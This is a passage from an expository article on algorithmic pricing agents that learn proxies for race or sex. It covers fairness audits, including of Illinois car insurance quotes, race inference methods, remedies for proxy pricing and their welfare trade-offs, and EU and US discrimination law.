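This rule gives the seller a reason to supply good data, because imprecise data can't produce a pass. But a fair seller close to the tolerance may need a very large audit. If H owns M only slightly more often than L, so that the true gap is 20 cents, the seller would need about 1,200 customers from each group to have an 80% chance of passing. With a true gap of 30 cents, it would need about 4,900.

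*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same difficulty with yes-or-no decisions such as credit approvals. Its auditor queries a model one case at a time and stops when the evidence for compliance or violation is strong enough. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often used up a realistic budget of queries without reaching a verdict.

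### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried their tests on car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected for 34 insurers in 923 Illinois ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. Premiums averaged $482 a year in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, compared with $356 elsewhere. The premiums were 35.5% higher in those 104 ZIP codes, but the state's figure for the cost of claims per insured car was only 11.6% higher.

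The parity regression controlled for the state's cost figure and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers failed the parity test, charging between $34 and $158 a year more in minority ZIP codes than in white ZIP codes of comparable risk. The corrected standard errors were 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, but the gaps were large enough to detect with either.

The results depended heavily on the limits chosen. To pass, an insurer had to keep the average gap below 5% of the mean premium, or $18.51, and the ratio of premiums between the two kinds of ZIP code within 0.80 to 1.25. Huang and Hooker took these limits from a draft Colorado insurance rule and from common practice in discrimination testing. No insurer met the first limit. On the ratio alone, Huang and Hooker's published intervals imply that 17 would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have lacked enough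 data to decide.

The coefficient-shift test measured how much the coefficient on risk changed when the minority variable was added to the regression, to check whether the state's cost figure was acting as a stand-in for race. With standard errors from the standard formula, the shift was not statistically significant for any of the 34 insurers. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average, and the shift became significant for all 34. For Farmers Automobile, for example, the coefficient shrank by 22.2%.

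Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer only if its coefficient also moved by more than 10%, which 16 did. They describe this threshold as their own judgement. A 5% threshold would have flagged all 34 insurers, and a 12% threshold only six. Because the shift is measured relative to the original coefficient, the test can rank insurers differently from the parity test. It flagged USAA Casualty, despite a price gap of only $35, because the risk figure had little effect on its premiums to begin with. It did not flag Metropolitan Group, which had a gap of $120.

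The correction makes the shift more certain, but not easier to interpret. These regressions used premiums, so they share the weakness of the region example above. An insurer that never considered race and set premiums from detailed local claims records could produce a shift if those records tracked an area's racial make-up more closely than the state's figure did. An insurer that used some other feature of an area purely as a stand-in for race could also produce one. Regressing claims on the same variables would help to distinguish these two cases.

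Huang and Hooker acknowledge several of these limits and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a judgement on any insurer. The data are for neighbourhoods, and the race variable comes from the census. The risk figures date from 2012 to 2014, the quotes date from 2017, and one driver can't represent an insurer's customers. The insurance industry had already objected that the state's figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own risk model. On average the parity regression explained only 44% of the variation in premiums, so it left out much of what set the prices. Still, any omitted cost factor would have to be large and closely tied to race to explain gaps of up to 43% in premiums.

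### When the auditor has to guess race

Sellers often don't record race, and US lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. Auditors then estimate it from names and addresses. A common method combines three sets of probabilities:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. American regulators used a version of this method in their 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loan pricing. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another violate that assumption.

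Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the method against 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They gave each voter the most probable label. The method labelled about 65% of self-described Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

When an auditor has to guess who belongs to each group, some people labelled H are actually L, so the average price for that label mixes the prices the two groups pay. Suppose the auditor's guesses in the device example are right for 80% of each group and the mistakes are random. People labelled H would then pay $8.72 on average and people labelled L $7.28, so the auditor would find a gap of $1.44 instead of $2.40. If the auditor instead labels every M owner as H and everyone else as L, the guesses are still right for 80% of each group, but the measured gap is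 $4.00. An auditor therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the estimate is too low or too high.

Both distortions appeared in North Carolina. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average premium that a standard driver of the same age and sex would pay in the same ZIP code. Based on stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabelling alone would have reduced that gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it measured $3.42. Inferred race also overstated the gap after the researchers controlled for age, sex, income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. For Asian voters, it understated the uncontrolled gap, at $1.77 instead of $2.04.

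This is partly because the method relies on where people live, as the premiums did. In areas where one group predominates, the method tends to assign that group's label to other residents too. An audit of a pricing agent that uses location would face the same problem. Xin and colleagues suggest treating results based on inferred race as a reason to look further, not as a final measure of discrimination.

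### Auditing an agent that keeps learning

The tests so far assume that the shop's prices don't change while the auditor collects them. Huang and Hooker advise submitting all requests within a short period and recording which version of the model answered each one. But a learning agent may change after every sale, so a version could last only a few seconds.

If an auditor reruns an ordinary test every week and stops as soon as it finds a gap, it will sooner or later find one by chance. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows for repeated checks. The auditor pretends to bet on each new pair of quotes, one for a customer from H and one for a customer from L. The quotes are rescaled so that $6 counts as 0 and $10 as 1. After each pair, the imaginary wealth changes by the rule

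new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (quote for H − quote for L))

The auditor must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the quotes. With λ at 0.5, wealth grows by half when H gets $10 and L gets $6, halves when the prices are reversed, and stays the same otherwise. If both groups face the same average price, the bets are fair, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks. In the device example, wealth would typically reach that level after about 13 pairs.

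The guarantee still holds if the model or the mix of customers changes during the audit. Chugg and colleagues tested this by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Their method kept its promised false alarm rate, while an ordinary test repeated on each new batch raised far too many false alarms. But the method is only guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then stays open. The agent in the device example lowers its price for M owners after a run of refusals and raises it again later. The test will usually detect a gap that lasts long enough, but it may take much longer to detect one that keeps closing.

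Exploration makes a gap harder to measure, but it also produces useful evidence. If the agent quotes every tenth customer the price it doesn't usually charge for their device, the gap between H and L shrinks from $2.40 to $1.92, but some people without M now see the $10 price. Among 10,000 customers, about 100 members of H without M would see it, and around 80 of them would buy in the group world, compared with 32 in the device world. Without exploration, only M owners would see $10, so their purchases could still show whether H and L respond differently to that price, but not how much the device matters within each group.

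An auditor's own queries can also change the prices, because a shop's agent may record an unaccepted quote as a refusal. In the example, the agent expects to earn $6.80 from quoting an M owner $10 and $6.00 from quoting $6. With a learning rate of 0.1, two refusals in a row lower the first estimate to $6.12 and then to $5.51, and the agent starts charging M owners $6. Two auditors who checked the price without buying could therefore make the gap disappear before a third auditor arrived. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same change would take 13 refusals.

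The test by Chugg and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it follows the prices the agent charges, including those the audit caused. The seller could keep audit queries out of the agent's training, but it would have to know which queries came from auditors and could then treat them differently. Auditors could buy the products, which is expensive, or ask for a frozen copy of the agent. Queries to a copy don't affect the live agent, but the copy becomes out of date.

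### Queries, records and the model itself

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | Whether changing the device changes the price; the gap between groups, if shoppers state their group | Who would buy, and any input the auditor didn't vary |
| Sales records | Who bought at which price; with group data, whether the device predicts demand within a group | Demand at prices the agent never tried |
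| The model | Its inputs, and how it combines them | Why customers respond as they do |

Outside queries isolate the effect of the device only if the auditor controls every other input, as the audits with scripted browsers tried to do. Access to the model removes this difficulty. For a simple model, the auditor can read the effect of a proxy from its coefficient, and for a complex one can change the input and watch the output, as Weerts and colleagues explain. The auditor can also look for stand-ins that don't appear in the list of inputs. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) adapts Datta and colleagues' definition, which looks for intermediate results inside a program, to models that add up weighted inputs:

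prediction = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

A search that considers parts of the sum can find combinations of weak inputs, like the pair of features described earlier.

A thorough search for proxies risks what Tschantz calls "proxy fishing". There are so many ways to measure association that a determined auditor could label almost any feature a proxy. Among 100 features unrelated to the group, about five would show a significant association at the 5% level by chance. Huang and Hooker propose fixing the tests and thresholds before seeing the data and applying a stricter standard when testing several variables at one company.

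Auditors with more access to a model don't always get an answer faster. Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared auditors who saw only a model's yes-or-no decisions with auditors who also saw the numerical scores behind them. Seeing the scores sharply reduced the number of queries needed for some fairness measures, but helped little when the gap was near the tolerance. A gap in scores is also not the same as a gap in decisions. The device agent's scores are its revenue estimates. These could show that it was about to change a price, but customers pay only the price.

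A seller that doesn't know its customers' demographic groups can't supply them to an auditor, however much access it grants. Xin and colleagues point to a proposal from a British government body under which a trusted third party would hold the demographic data, link it to a company's records and report the results. The auditor would then have real group data without the company ever receiving it.

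## Constraining a pricing agent, and who gains or loses

A seller who finds that its pricing agent relies on a proxy can withhold data from the agent, correct its estimates, change its reward or forbid certain prices. The device example can be used to compare the costs of these remedies. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below describe the group world, where what customers will pay depends only on their group.

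### Taking data away

Blinding, the weakest remedy, doesn't change the $2.40 gap between H and L because the agent still has the device data. The seller could remove that data as well. If the agent has no other data, it then charges everyone $6 and the gap closes.

Suppose the agent also receives the customer's region, and 70% of H and 30% of L live in the north. With both features, it charges $10 only to northerners who own M, and the average quote is $8.24 for H and $6.24 for L. If the seller drops the device as a suspect feature, the agent charges all northerners $10, because 62% of them would pay it. The gap between the groups' average quotes shrinks from $2.00 to $1.60, but the averages rise to $8.80 for H and $7.20 for L, so both groups are worse off.

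Dubé and Misra found a similar effect in simulations based on ZipRecruiter's customers. They worked out the most profitable prices for 62 combinations of the information on the registration form and measured customers' surplus, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they did pay. Customers as a whole did worse than under the best single price in all 62 cases, but giving the seller less information did not always help customers. Average surplus was almost $1 lower when the seller could use only the job benefits a firm offered than when it could also use the type of company and the number of job slots. However, removing the job category or the state raised surplus.

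### Averaging the group out of the price

The actuarial definition of proxy discrimination comes with its own remedy. The seller first estimates demand separately for each group, then averages the estimates using the same weights for everyone:

h(x) = Σₐ P*(a) × μ(x, a)

For a shop, μ(x, a) is the share of customers with features x in group a who would buy at a given price, and P*(a) is the weight given to group a.

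The usual choice for P* is each group's share of all customers, which, as shown earlier, lowers the price for M owners to $6 in the group world. But *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* also allows other weights that society considers justified. If the seller gave H a weight of 75%, the estimated share of customers who would pay $10 would be 65% regardless of device, and the agent would charge everyone $10. No price would depend on a proxy, but half of the customers would not buy the product.

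The remedy can also remove more than the proxy effect. In the halfway world, half of the device's link with demand is unrelated to group, yet the device stops affecting the price. This is because the averaged estimate for M owners is 59%, just below the 60% needed to make $10 worthwhile.

The averaged estimates deliberately mispredict sales, which creates a further problem if the agent keeps learning. The formula estimates that 50% of M owners would pay $10, when 68% would. Lindholm and colleagues note that non-discriminatory prices typically lack this kind of agreement with actual results. An agent that kept updating the averaged estimates from its own sales would correct the mismatch and reintroduce the proxy. To prevent this, the seller would have to keep separate estimates for each group and average them again after every update.

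### Penalising price gaps in the reward

The seller can instead leave the data alone and make unequal prices less rewarding. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, did this for a Q-learning agent that used a small neural network. They worked at the data unit of the Spanish bank BBVA. Their reward adds a price term and a fairness term:

r = β_p × exp(−(p − p_t)² / σ_p) + β_f × exp(−(f − f_t)² / σ_f)

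Here p is the price the customer accepted, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, or a penalty if the customer refused. The fairness score is f, and the targets are p_t and f_t. Each term is largest when the agent hits its target. The weights β_p and β_f set how much each term counts, and the σ values set how quickly the reward falls as p and f move away from their targets.

The fairness score is a version of Jain's index, which engineers use to check whether computers on a network get similar shares of its capacity. For n groups with average prices g, the index is

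J = (Σ g)² / (n × Σ g²)

The fairness index equals 1 when all groups pay the same average price. Maestre and colleagues apply it to the distance between each group's average price and the highest price allowed, so that the agent can't raise the index by raising everyone's price.

In their simulation, four groups of customers reacted to prices in different ways.

| Goal given to the agent | Fairness score | Expected revenue | Average price for each group |
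|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 0.62 | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Revenue, with a fairness target of 0.75 | 0.76 | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Revenue, with a fairness target of 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 0.99 | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |

Raising the score from 0.62 to 0.88 reduced revenue by 18%. The agent raised the score mainly by cutting the two highest prices, so the group that already paid least gained nothing. The revenue loss may not carry over to a real shop, since one simulated group was more likely to buy as the price rose and another ignored the price.

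The score can mislead because it depends on the price ceiling. In the device example, the average quotes of $9.20 and $6.80 score 0.74 with a $10 ceiling. If the seller raises the ceiling to $20 without changing any quotes, the score becomes 0.99. A seller could therefore meet a fairness target by allowing prices that its agent never charges.

A penalty also lets the agent discriminate when doing so is profitable enough. Suppose the seller subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every dollar of the gap between H and L. Pricing by device earns 40 cents more per customer than a single price and creates a gap of $2.40. The agent keeps the gap if the penalty is below about 17 cents per dollar and closes it completely above that. Customers who dislike unequal prices, like those in Buchali's simulation, impose a similar penalty by buying less.

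### Limits that the agent may not break

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, study an agent that sets a price for each of two groups and must always satisfy

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ λ × |p₁* − p₂*|

where p₁* and p₂* are the prices that would earn most without the limit, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In the device example, a seller who could see the groups would charge $10 and $6. With λ at 0.5, it may keep a gap of $2. Its best choice is to charge H $8 and L $6, which earns $6.20 per customer instead of $7.00. The members of H who would pay only $6 still don't buy.

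The agent doesn't know p₁* and p₂* in advance, so it has to learn how much discrimination the rule allows. Chen and colleagues' algorithm first searches for the two unrestricted prices while staying within the limit. It then tries pairs of prices that satisfy the estimated limit and uses the best pair for all later customers.

While it learns, the agent earns less revenue than a seller who knows demand from the start and obeys the same rule. This shortfall is called regret. Without a fairness rule, regret grows with the square root of T, the number of selling rounds. Under this rule it grows with T^(4/5), and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(4/5) is about 63,000, although the actual losses also depend on constants that these formulas leave out. Chen and colleagues mention parallel work by Cohen and colleagues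 in which the limit is a fixed amount, such as $2, and regret grows only with √T.

Chen and colleagues prefer the relative limit because a regulator could apply the same λ to every product. But the relative limit allows the widest price gaps where the two groups' demand differs most, which is where a proxy does the most damage. A fixed limit avoids this problem, and an agent can learn to obey it at much lower cost.

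Limits on offered prices don't ensure that the groups pay the same. Under device pricing, the average quote is $9.20 in H and $6.80 in L, but customers who buy pay an average of $9.05 and $6.19, so the gap grows from $2.40 to $2.86. Xu, Qiao and Wang (2023), in *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing*, require both the average offer and the average accepted price to be equal across groups. A seller who offers each group one fixed price can generally meet both conditions only by charging everyone the same, but random discounts give the seller more options.

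In their example, group 1 makes up 30% of customers and group 2 makes up 70%. Half of each group would buy at $1. At $0.70, 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 would buy, and at $0.625 the shares are 60% and 80%. The best single price is $1, which earns $0.50 per customer. The seller can raise this to about $0.51 by offering group 1 $0.625 with probability 20/29 and group 2 $0.70 with probability 25/29, and offering $1 otherwise. Both groups then get an average offer of about $0.74 and pay an average of about $0.73 when they buy. The share of customers who buy rises from 50% in each group to 57% of group 1 and 76% of group 2.

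Xu, Qiao and Wang's learning algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and, in stages that grow longer over time, discards those that turn out to be unfair or unprofitable. It always gives both groups the same average offer. Regret and the total gap in accepted prices both grow with √T. The average gap per customer therefore shrinks towards zero, and they prove that no algorithm with the lowest possible regret can shrink it much faster.

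Equal average prices can also be imposed on an agent that has many features, and Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, derive the best prices for that case. They assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, D(x, a) + βₐ × p, with βₐ negative. The best price is then

p(x, a) = [−D(x, a) + ξ(a) × k] / (2βₐ)

With k at zero, this is the ordinary revenue-maximising price. The value of k grows with the gap the rule has to close. For the group that would pay more, ξ(a) is one divided by the group's share of customers, and for the other group it is minus one divided by that group's share. Prices therefore fall by a uniform amount within the higher-paying group and rise by a uniform amount within the other. If both groups react equally to price, the smaller group's prices move further. For example, if the higher-paying group makes up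 a quarter of customers and pays $2.00 more on average, its prices fall by $1.50 and everyone else's rise by $0.50.

If the seller has to obey the same rule without seeing the groups, ξ(a) becomes its average among customers with features x. To undo the proxy's effect, the seller must then use the proxy itself to estimate how likely each customer is to belong to each group. Kallus and Zhou show that when the groups differ only in their features, blinding the seller raises prices for every member of the lower-priced group and some members of the higher-priced group, including people it is meant to protect.

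### Two groups, one set of prices

Two groups can pay the same average price but face very different individual prices, so a stricter rule requires the distribution of prices to be the same for both groups. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* works out how a monopolist would set prices under this rule if it knew exactly how much each customer was willing to pay. The rule applies among customers who cost the same to serve.

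Suppose the groups are equally large and costs are zero. The seller can satisfy the rule by pairing each member of H with a member of L and charging both the same price. If the two would pay v_H and v_L, its best revenue per customer from the pair is

max{min(v_H, v_L), v_H / 2, v_L / 2}

For each pair of buyers, the seller either charges the lower of their two values and sells to both, or charges the higher value and sells to only one. Charging the higher value earns more when it is more than double the lower. The seller then looks for the pairing that earns the most in total. This is an optimal-transport problem, in which one matches two distributions to minimize total cost or maximize total gain.

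In the example, the seller should pair people who would both pay $10 wherever it can. These pairs include 20% of each group, and the seller charges them $10. Another 20% of each group are in pairs who would both pay $6, and the seller charges them $6. The remaining 60% are in pairs of an H member who would pay $10 and an L member who would pay $6, and the seller charges both $6. Both groups now face the same prices, $10 for a fifth of their members and $6 for the rest. The seller earns $6.80 per customer, compared with $8.00 if it could charge everyone the most they would pay. The $1.20 per customer it gives up goes entirely to H, whose members save $2.40 on average, while members of L pay exactly what the product is worth to them.

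When customers differ more in what they would pay, some lose the product. If one would pay $10 and another $4, the seller earns $10 by charging both $10 and only $8 by charging both $4. It therefore quotes both $10, knowing the second customer will refuse. The refused quote costs the seller little and lets it charge the first customer $10 without breaking the rule.

In the general solution, customers with middling values pay less than their limit, those with the highest values pay their full limit, and those with the lowest values face prices they won't accept. Either group can gain more than the other, but a group's surplus shrinks as its share of customers grows, because the seller tailors its prices more closely to the larger group. In one version of the model, with equal groups and no costs, the seller captures at least 95% of the possible gains from trade, compared with less than 40%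 under a single price.

Tightening the rule can hurt L, the group with lower values. When the rule covers only offered prices, members of L usually keep some surplus. If the groups must also make the same purchases at the same prices, the seller does best by pairing customers by rank, the highest value in H with the highest in L and so on down, and charging each pair the lower value. Members of L then keep no surplus. When L is the poorer group, the stricter rule therefore leaves the people it was meant to help worse off.

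### When the remedy needs the attribute

| Remedy | When the seller needs group data |
|---|---|
| Blinding | Never |
| Dropping suspect features | To find out which features to drop |
| Averaging the group out | Whenever it updates its demand estimates |
| Penalty in the reward | To calculate each group's average price |
| Limit on the gap between groups | Usually at every quote |
| Cap on the spread of all prices | Never |

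Most of the remedies that work need the protected attribute, which blinding removes. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing* proposes that a trusted third party hold it. The insurer sends the third party disguised features and claims, and the third party fits a separate model for each group and returns a price averaged across groups.

The third party could also work with deliberately scrambled labels. If each customer's label had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, 68% of those labelled H and 32% of those labelled L would buy at $10. Since the third party knows the error rate, it can solve two equations to recover the true figures of 80% and 20%. The paper also gives a method for cases where the error rate is unknown.

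If a customer's group affects the price, asking customers which group they belong to gives them a reason to lie. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* proposes a policy that charges both groups the same price while it learns, so nobody gains from a false answer. The policy then limits the price gap to a fixed amount. Once buyers can see that the gap is smaller than the cost of pretending to belong to the other group, they have no reason to pretend, and regret grows only with √T, where T is the time horizon.

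A cap on the difference between the highest and lowest price doesn't depend on customers' groups, so a seller can obey it and an auditor can check it without data on race or sex. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, studied a monopolist who knows what everyone would pay. They found that for common patterns of demand, a tighter cap generally raises customers' surplus, lowers the seller's profit, and lowers the two combined because fewer people buy. In the device example, any cap below about $2.82 makes the agent charge everyone $6.

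### The same price gap in two markets

These remedies assume that the price gap harms somebody, but whether it does depends on what the seller would charge otherwise. If the seller has no costs, total surplus is the seller's revenue plus the customers' surplus. The table compares a single price with device pricing when H makes up half of customers and when it makes up three quarters. All amounts are averages per customer.

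| | H is 50%, one price | H is 50%, by device | H is 75%, one price | H is 75%, by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $6 | $10 or $6 | $10 | $10 or $6 |
| Share who buy | 100% | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| Seller's revenue | $6.00 | $6.40 | $6.50 | $7.00 |
| Customers' surplus | $2.00 | $0.64 | $0.00 | $0.64 |
| Total surplus | $8.00 | $7.04 | $6.50 | $7.64 |

When the groups are equal in size, device pricing harms both. Average surplus falls from $3.20 to $0.64 in H and from $0.80 to $0.64 in L, and 16% of each group stop buying. When H is larger, the single price is already $10, so device pricing lowers the price for some customers and raises it for nobody. In both markets, the average quote is $9.20 for H and $6.80 for L, so an auditor who measured only the gap could not tell the two markets apart.

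Device pricing also satisfies equal access, a fairness test discussed by Kallus and Zhou that requires the same share of each group to buy. That share is 84% in both markets. They think the right test depends on the product. Equal average prices matter most for ordinary consumer goods, equal prices for equal risk matter in lending and insurance, and equal access matters for goods such as vaccines.

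### The case for personalised prices

Personalised prices can bring in people whom a single price shuts out. Kallus and Zhou describe a possible "triple bottom line" in which lower prices for some customers let more people buy, make them better off and raise revenue. Their case studies are an optional vaccine in Sweden and small loans. The argument works best when the new buyers are those who benefit most, such as poorer households that would skip a vaccine at full price.

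CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, claims more broadly that personalised pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who are often on lower incomes, and that stores unsure of a customer's limit tend to price below their best guess. CCIA has a stake in the outcome as a lobby group, but the ZipRecruiter data partly support its claim. Under Dubé and Misra's fully personalised prices, 63% of the firms would have paid less than the best single price of $327. Those firms tended to be small and to hire part-time staff.

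The other 37% lost more in total than the majority gained. Average surplus fell from about $95 to $71 per firm, a drop of 25%. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on how gains and losses are weighted. Dubé and Misra also calculated two averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus, and these rose by 1% and 39%. With personalised prices capped at $499, the ordinary average was only 2% lower than under the best single price, but customers were 11% worse off than under the $249 single price ZipRecruiter actually chose.

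Estimates for ride-hailing show a similar split. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, prices based on how much riders mind paying more or waiting longer would leave 62.5% of them better off than uniform prices would. But riders' total surplus would fall by 2% to 3%, and the platform's profits would rise by about 8%. Neither study compares racial groups or sexes, so it is unclear whether any particular protected group is in the majority who gain.

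### The case against

Critics worry that sellers will take more of their customers' surplus as data improve. In a discussion published by The Capitol Forum, one speaker argued that personalised pricing would take all of it. In theory, a monopolist would do this if it knew the most each customer would pay. Dubé and Misra's prices for ZipRecruiter, which used all of its registration data, would have earned only 30% of the profit from charging each firm the most it would pay. Better data could still capture the remaining 70%.

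Surplus is also a poor measure of harm when people's willingness to pay doesn't reflect how much they benefit. It counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, and it treats a borrower who is desperate for a loan as one who values it highly. Kallus and Zhou cite a New York City study in which women paid 7% more on average than men for comparable products, such as pink razors. A pricing agent would interpret that as stronger demand, even though the pink razors work no better.

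The most serious objection to personalised prices is that poorer customers may pay more. The case for them assumes that people on low incomes refuse high prices, but people also accept high prices when they lack good alternatives. At Staples, lower-income customers paid more on average because they lived further from a rival shop. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* also notes that the group willing to pay more may be the one with worse alternatives.

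Suppose H is the poorer group, and its members accept $10 because the nearest other seller is an hour away. When the groups are equal in size, switching from a single price to device pricing costs each member of H $2.56 on average and each member of L 16 cents. The remedies that equalise prices, including the optimal-transport solution, then help the poorer group. The optimal-transport solution gives all of the customers' savings to H, so if H is instead the richer group, poorer customers gain nothing from it.

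The higher price may eventually attract new shops to the area, but a shop also needs enough customers, and until one opens the existing customers keep paying it. A rule requiring a single price doesn't always protect them either. In the market where H makes up three quarters of customers, the seller would respond by charging everyone $10. H would lose the cheaper quotes that some of its members got through their devices, and the share of L who buy would fall from 84% to 20%.

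## Discrimination law and the learned proxy

Most of the remedies above reduce the seller's revenue, so it matters whether the law requires them. A customer who sues over a learned price must show that the law protects her group and covers the product, that her group pays more, and that the price tracks the group closely enough to meet the legal standard. The seller can then usually try to justify the price. American law often also requires proof that somebody intended the difference, and a claim will usually fail on that requirement if the seller's agent found the proxy unaided.

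### A claim in the European Union

Suppose the shop in the device example sells in the EU and H is an ethnic minority such as the Roma. Two EU directives against discrimination apply to shops, and member states must write them into their own law. The 2000 Racial Equality Directive covers ethnic origin, and a 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the EU rules on discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation cover only employment, although many member states go further in their national laws.

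He works through a similar case, in which a bookshop's location-based prices cost people in mostly Roma streets 20% more. EU discrimination law covers both the group and the product. The price difference is also enough, because the EU's Court of Justice requires no particular degree of seriousness. The customer's main difficulty is finding out about the difference. For example, a customer who sees a price of $10 doesn't know that other people see $6, let alone which group they belong to.

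Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as statistics, the directive requires the seller to prove that there was none. In the device example, price quotes from a few dozen volunteers would probably be enough. A blinded seller there could have an innocent explanation that it can't prove. To show that the device predicts demand equally well within H and L, the seller needs to know who belongs to which group, and EU data-protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data.

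The claimant may not have to belong to H. In *Chez/Nikolova* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six metres up in mostly Roma districts and 1.7 metres up elsewhere, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. Ms Nikolova, who lived in one of the mostly Roma districts and couldn't read her meter, said she was not Roma. The Court held that the directive protected her anyway. On that reasoning, the members of L who own M and pay $10 might also be able to complain.

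### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse on grounds of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage. Neither kind requires intent, and a seller can justify indirect discrimination but almost never direct discrimination.

A price that looks neutral can still discriminate directly. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and a woman of the same age did not. The judges treated this as direct sex discrimination because the rule disadvantaged only men.

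Weerts and colleagues argue that a proxy leads to direct discrimination if it is inextricably linked to the protected attribute and significantly influences the outcome. The Court of Justice accepted pregnancy as such a proxy for sex. Its approach is somewhat looser than the British one, which requires everyone the rule disadvantages to belong to the protected group. But Weerts and colleagues conclude that a probable link is not enough under either approach.

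The device therefore doesn't meet the test, because one in five members of H doesn't own M and one in five members of L does. The test concerns how the device relates to the group and to the price, not why M owners will pay more, so the answer is the same in the group world and the device world.

A learning agent could come closer by combining features. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Attendance alone is now a weak indicator of sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. A court would probably also want an explanation for the link. In one American dataset they examine, everyone born in Laos is listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 such people. They doubt that this would suffice, because the Court has held that country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin.

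Under the *Chez* ruling, a practice is also direct discrimination if the company introduced it, or kept it, for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks a shop that varies its prices only for profit does not meet this test, and he knows of no real case of automated pricing that does. But if the seller's analysts discover that the device works only because it identifies members of H, and they leave the price in place, a claimant could argue that the seller is keeping it for a reason connected with ethnic origin, an argument available only in the group world.

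### Whether profit is a good enough reason

A claim of indirect discrimination is more promising, because the $2.40 gap puts H at a disadvantage in both worlds. The seller must then show that the price is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Zuiderveen Borgesius finds arguments for and against treating higher profit as a legitimate aim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and in 2017 the Court relied on that freedom when it accepted an employer's wish to look neutral to its customers. But the aims the Court has accepted tend to be more specific, such as preventing fraud. It has also held that governments can't justify discrimination merely by saving money.

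If a court accepted the aim, it would ask whether the seller could earn as much in a way that harmed H less. An agent with only device data could not. The court would then weigh the seller's gain from pricing by device, 40 cents per customer, against the harm. In the group world, as calculated earlier, members of H lose $2.56 each on average and members of L lose 16 cents. In the device world, the losses are $2.18 and 54 cents. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that the size of the price difference, whether the product is a necessity, and the seller's market power could also matter.

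The seller has a better argument in the device world, where it can say that M owners in both groups value the product more, than in the group world, where it can say only that members of H will pay more. Insurance law offers some support for treating the two differently. The 2004 directive originally let member states allow insurers to use sex in setting premiums if accurate data showed that it affected risk. The Court struck down this exemption in *Test-Achats* (2011), even though, as Weerts and colleagues note, sex helps to predict claims. Accurate prediction is therefore not a defence for using the protected attribute itself.

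The European Commission's guidance on the ruling still allowed insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they were risk factors in their own right. A natural check is whether engine size predicts claims among men and women separately, as the device predicts demand within each group in the device world. An insurer that removed sex from its agent's inputs could still fail this check if the agent found a proxy that predicted claims only because it indicated sex.

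### Prices by nationality or residence

The Racial Equality Directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, but other EU rules do, including the Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018. A Belgian who orders from a German shop's website and collects the goods in Germany must get the same terms as a German customer. But the shop may run a Belgian website with different prices, and it does not have to deliver to Belgium.

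The regulation also excludes transactions that take place entirely within one member state, so an agent selling within Germany would not break it by learning to charge more in some postcodes than in others. Customers who challenged the prices would have to show that charging by postcode put an ethnic group or one sex at a disadvantage.

### The United States

The idea of indirect discrimination came from the United States, where lawyers call it disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test-score requirements excluded Black applicants but had little to do with the jobs. Disparate impact applies only under certain statutes, and no federal statute applies it to ordinary retail prices.

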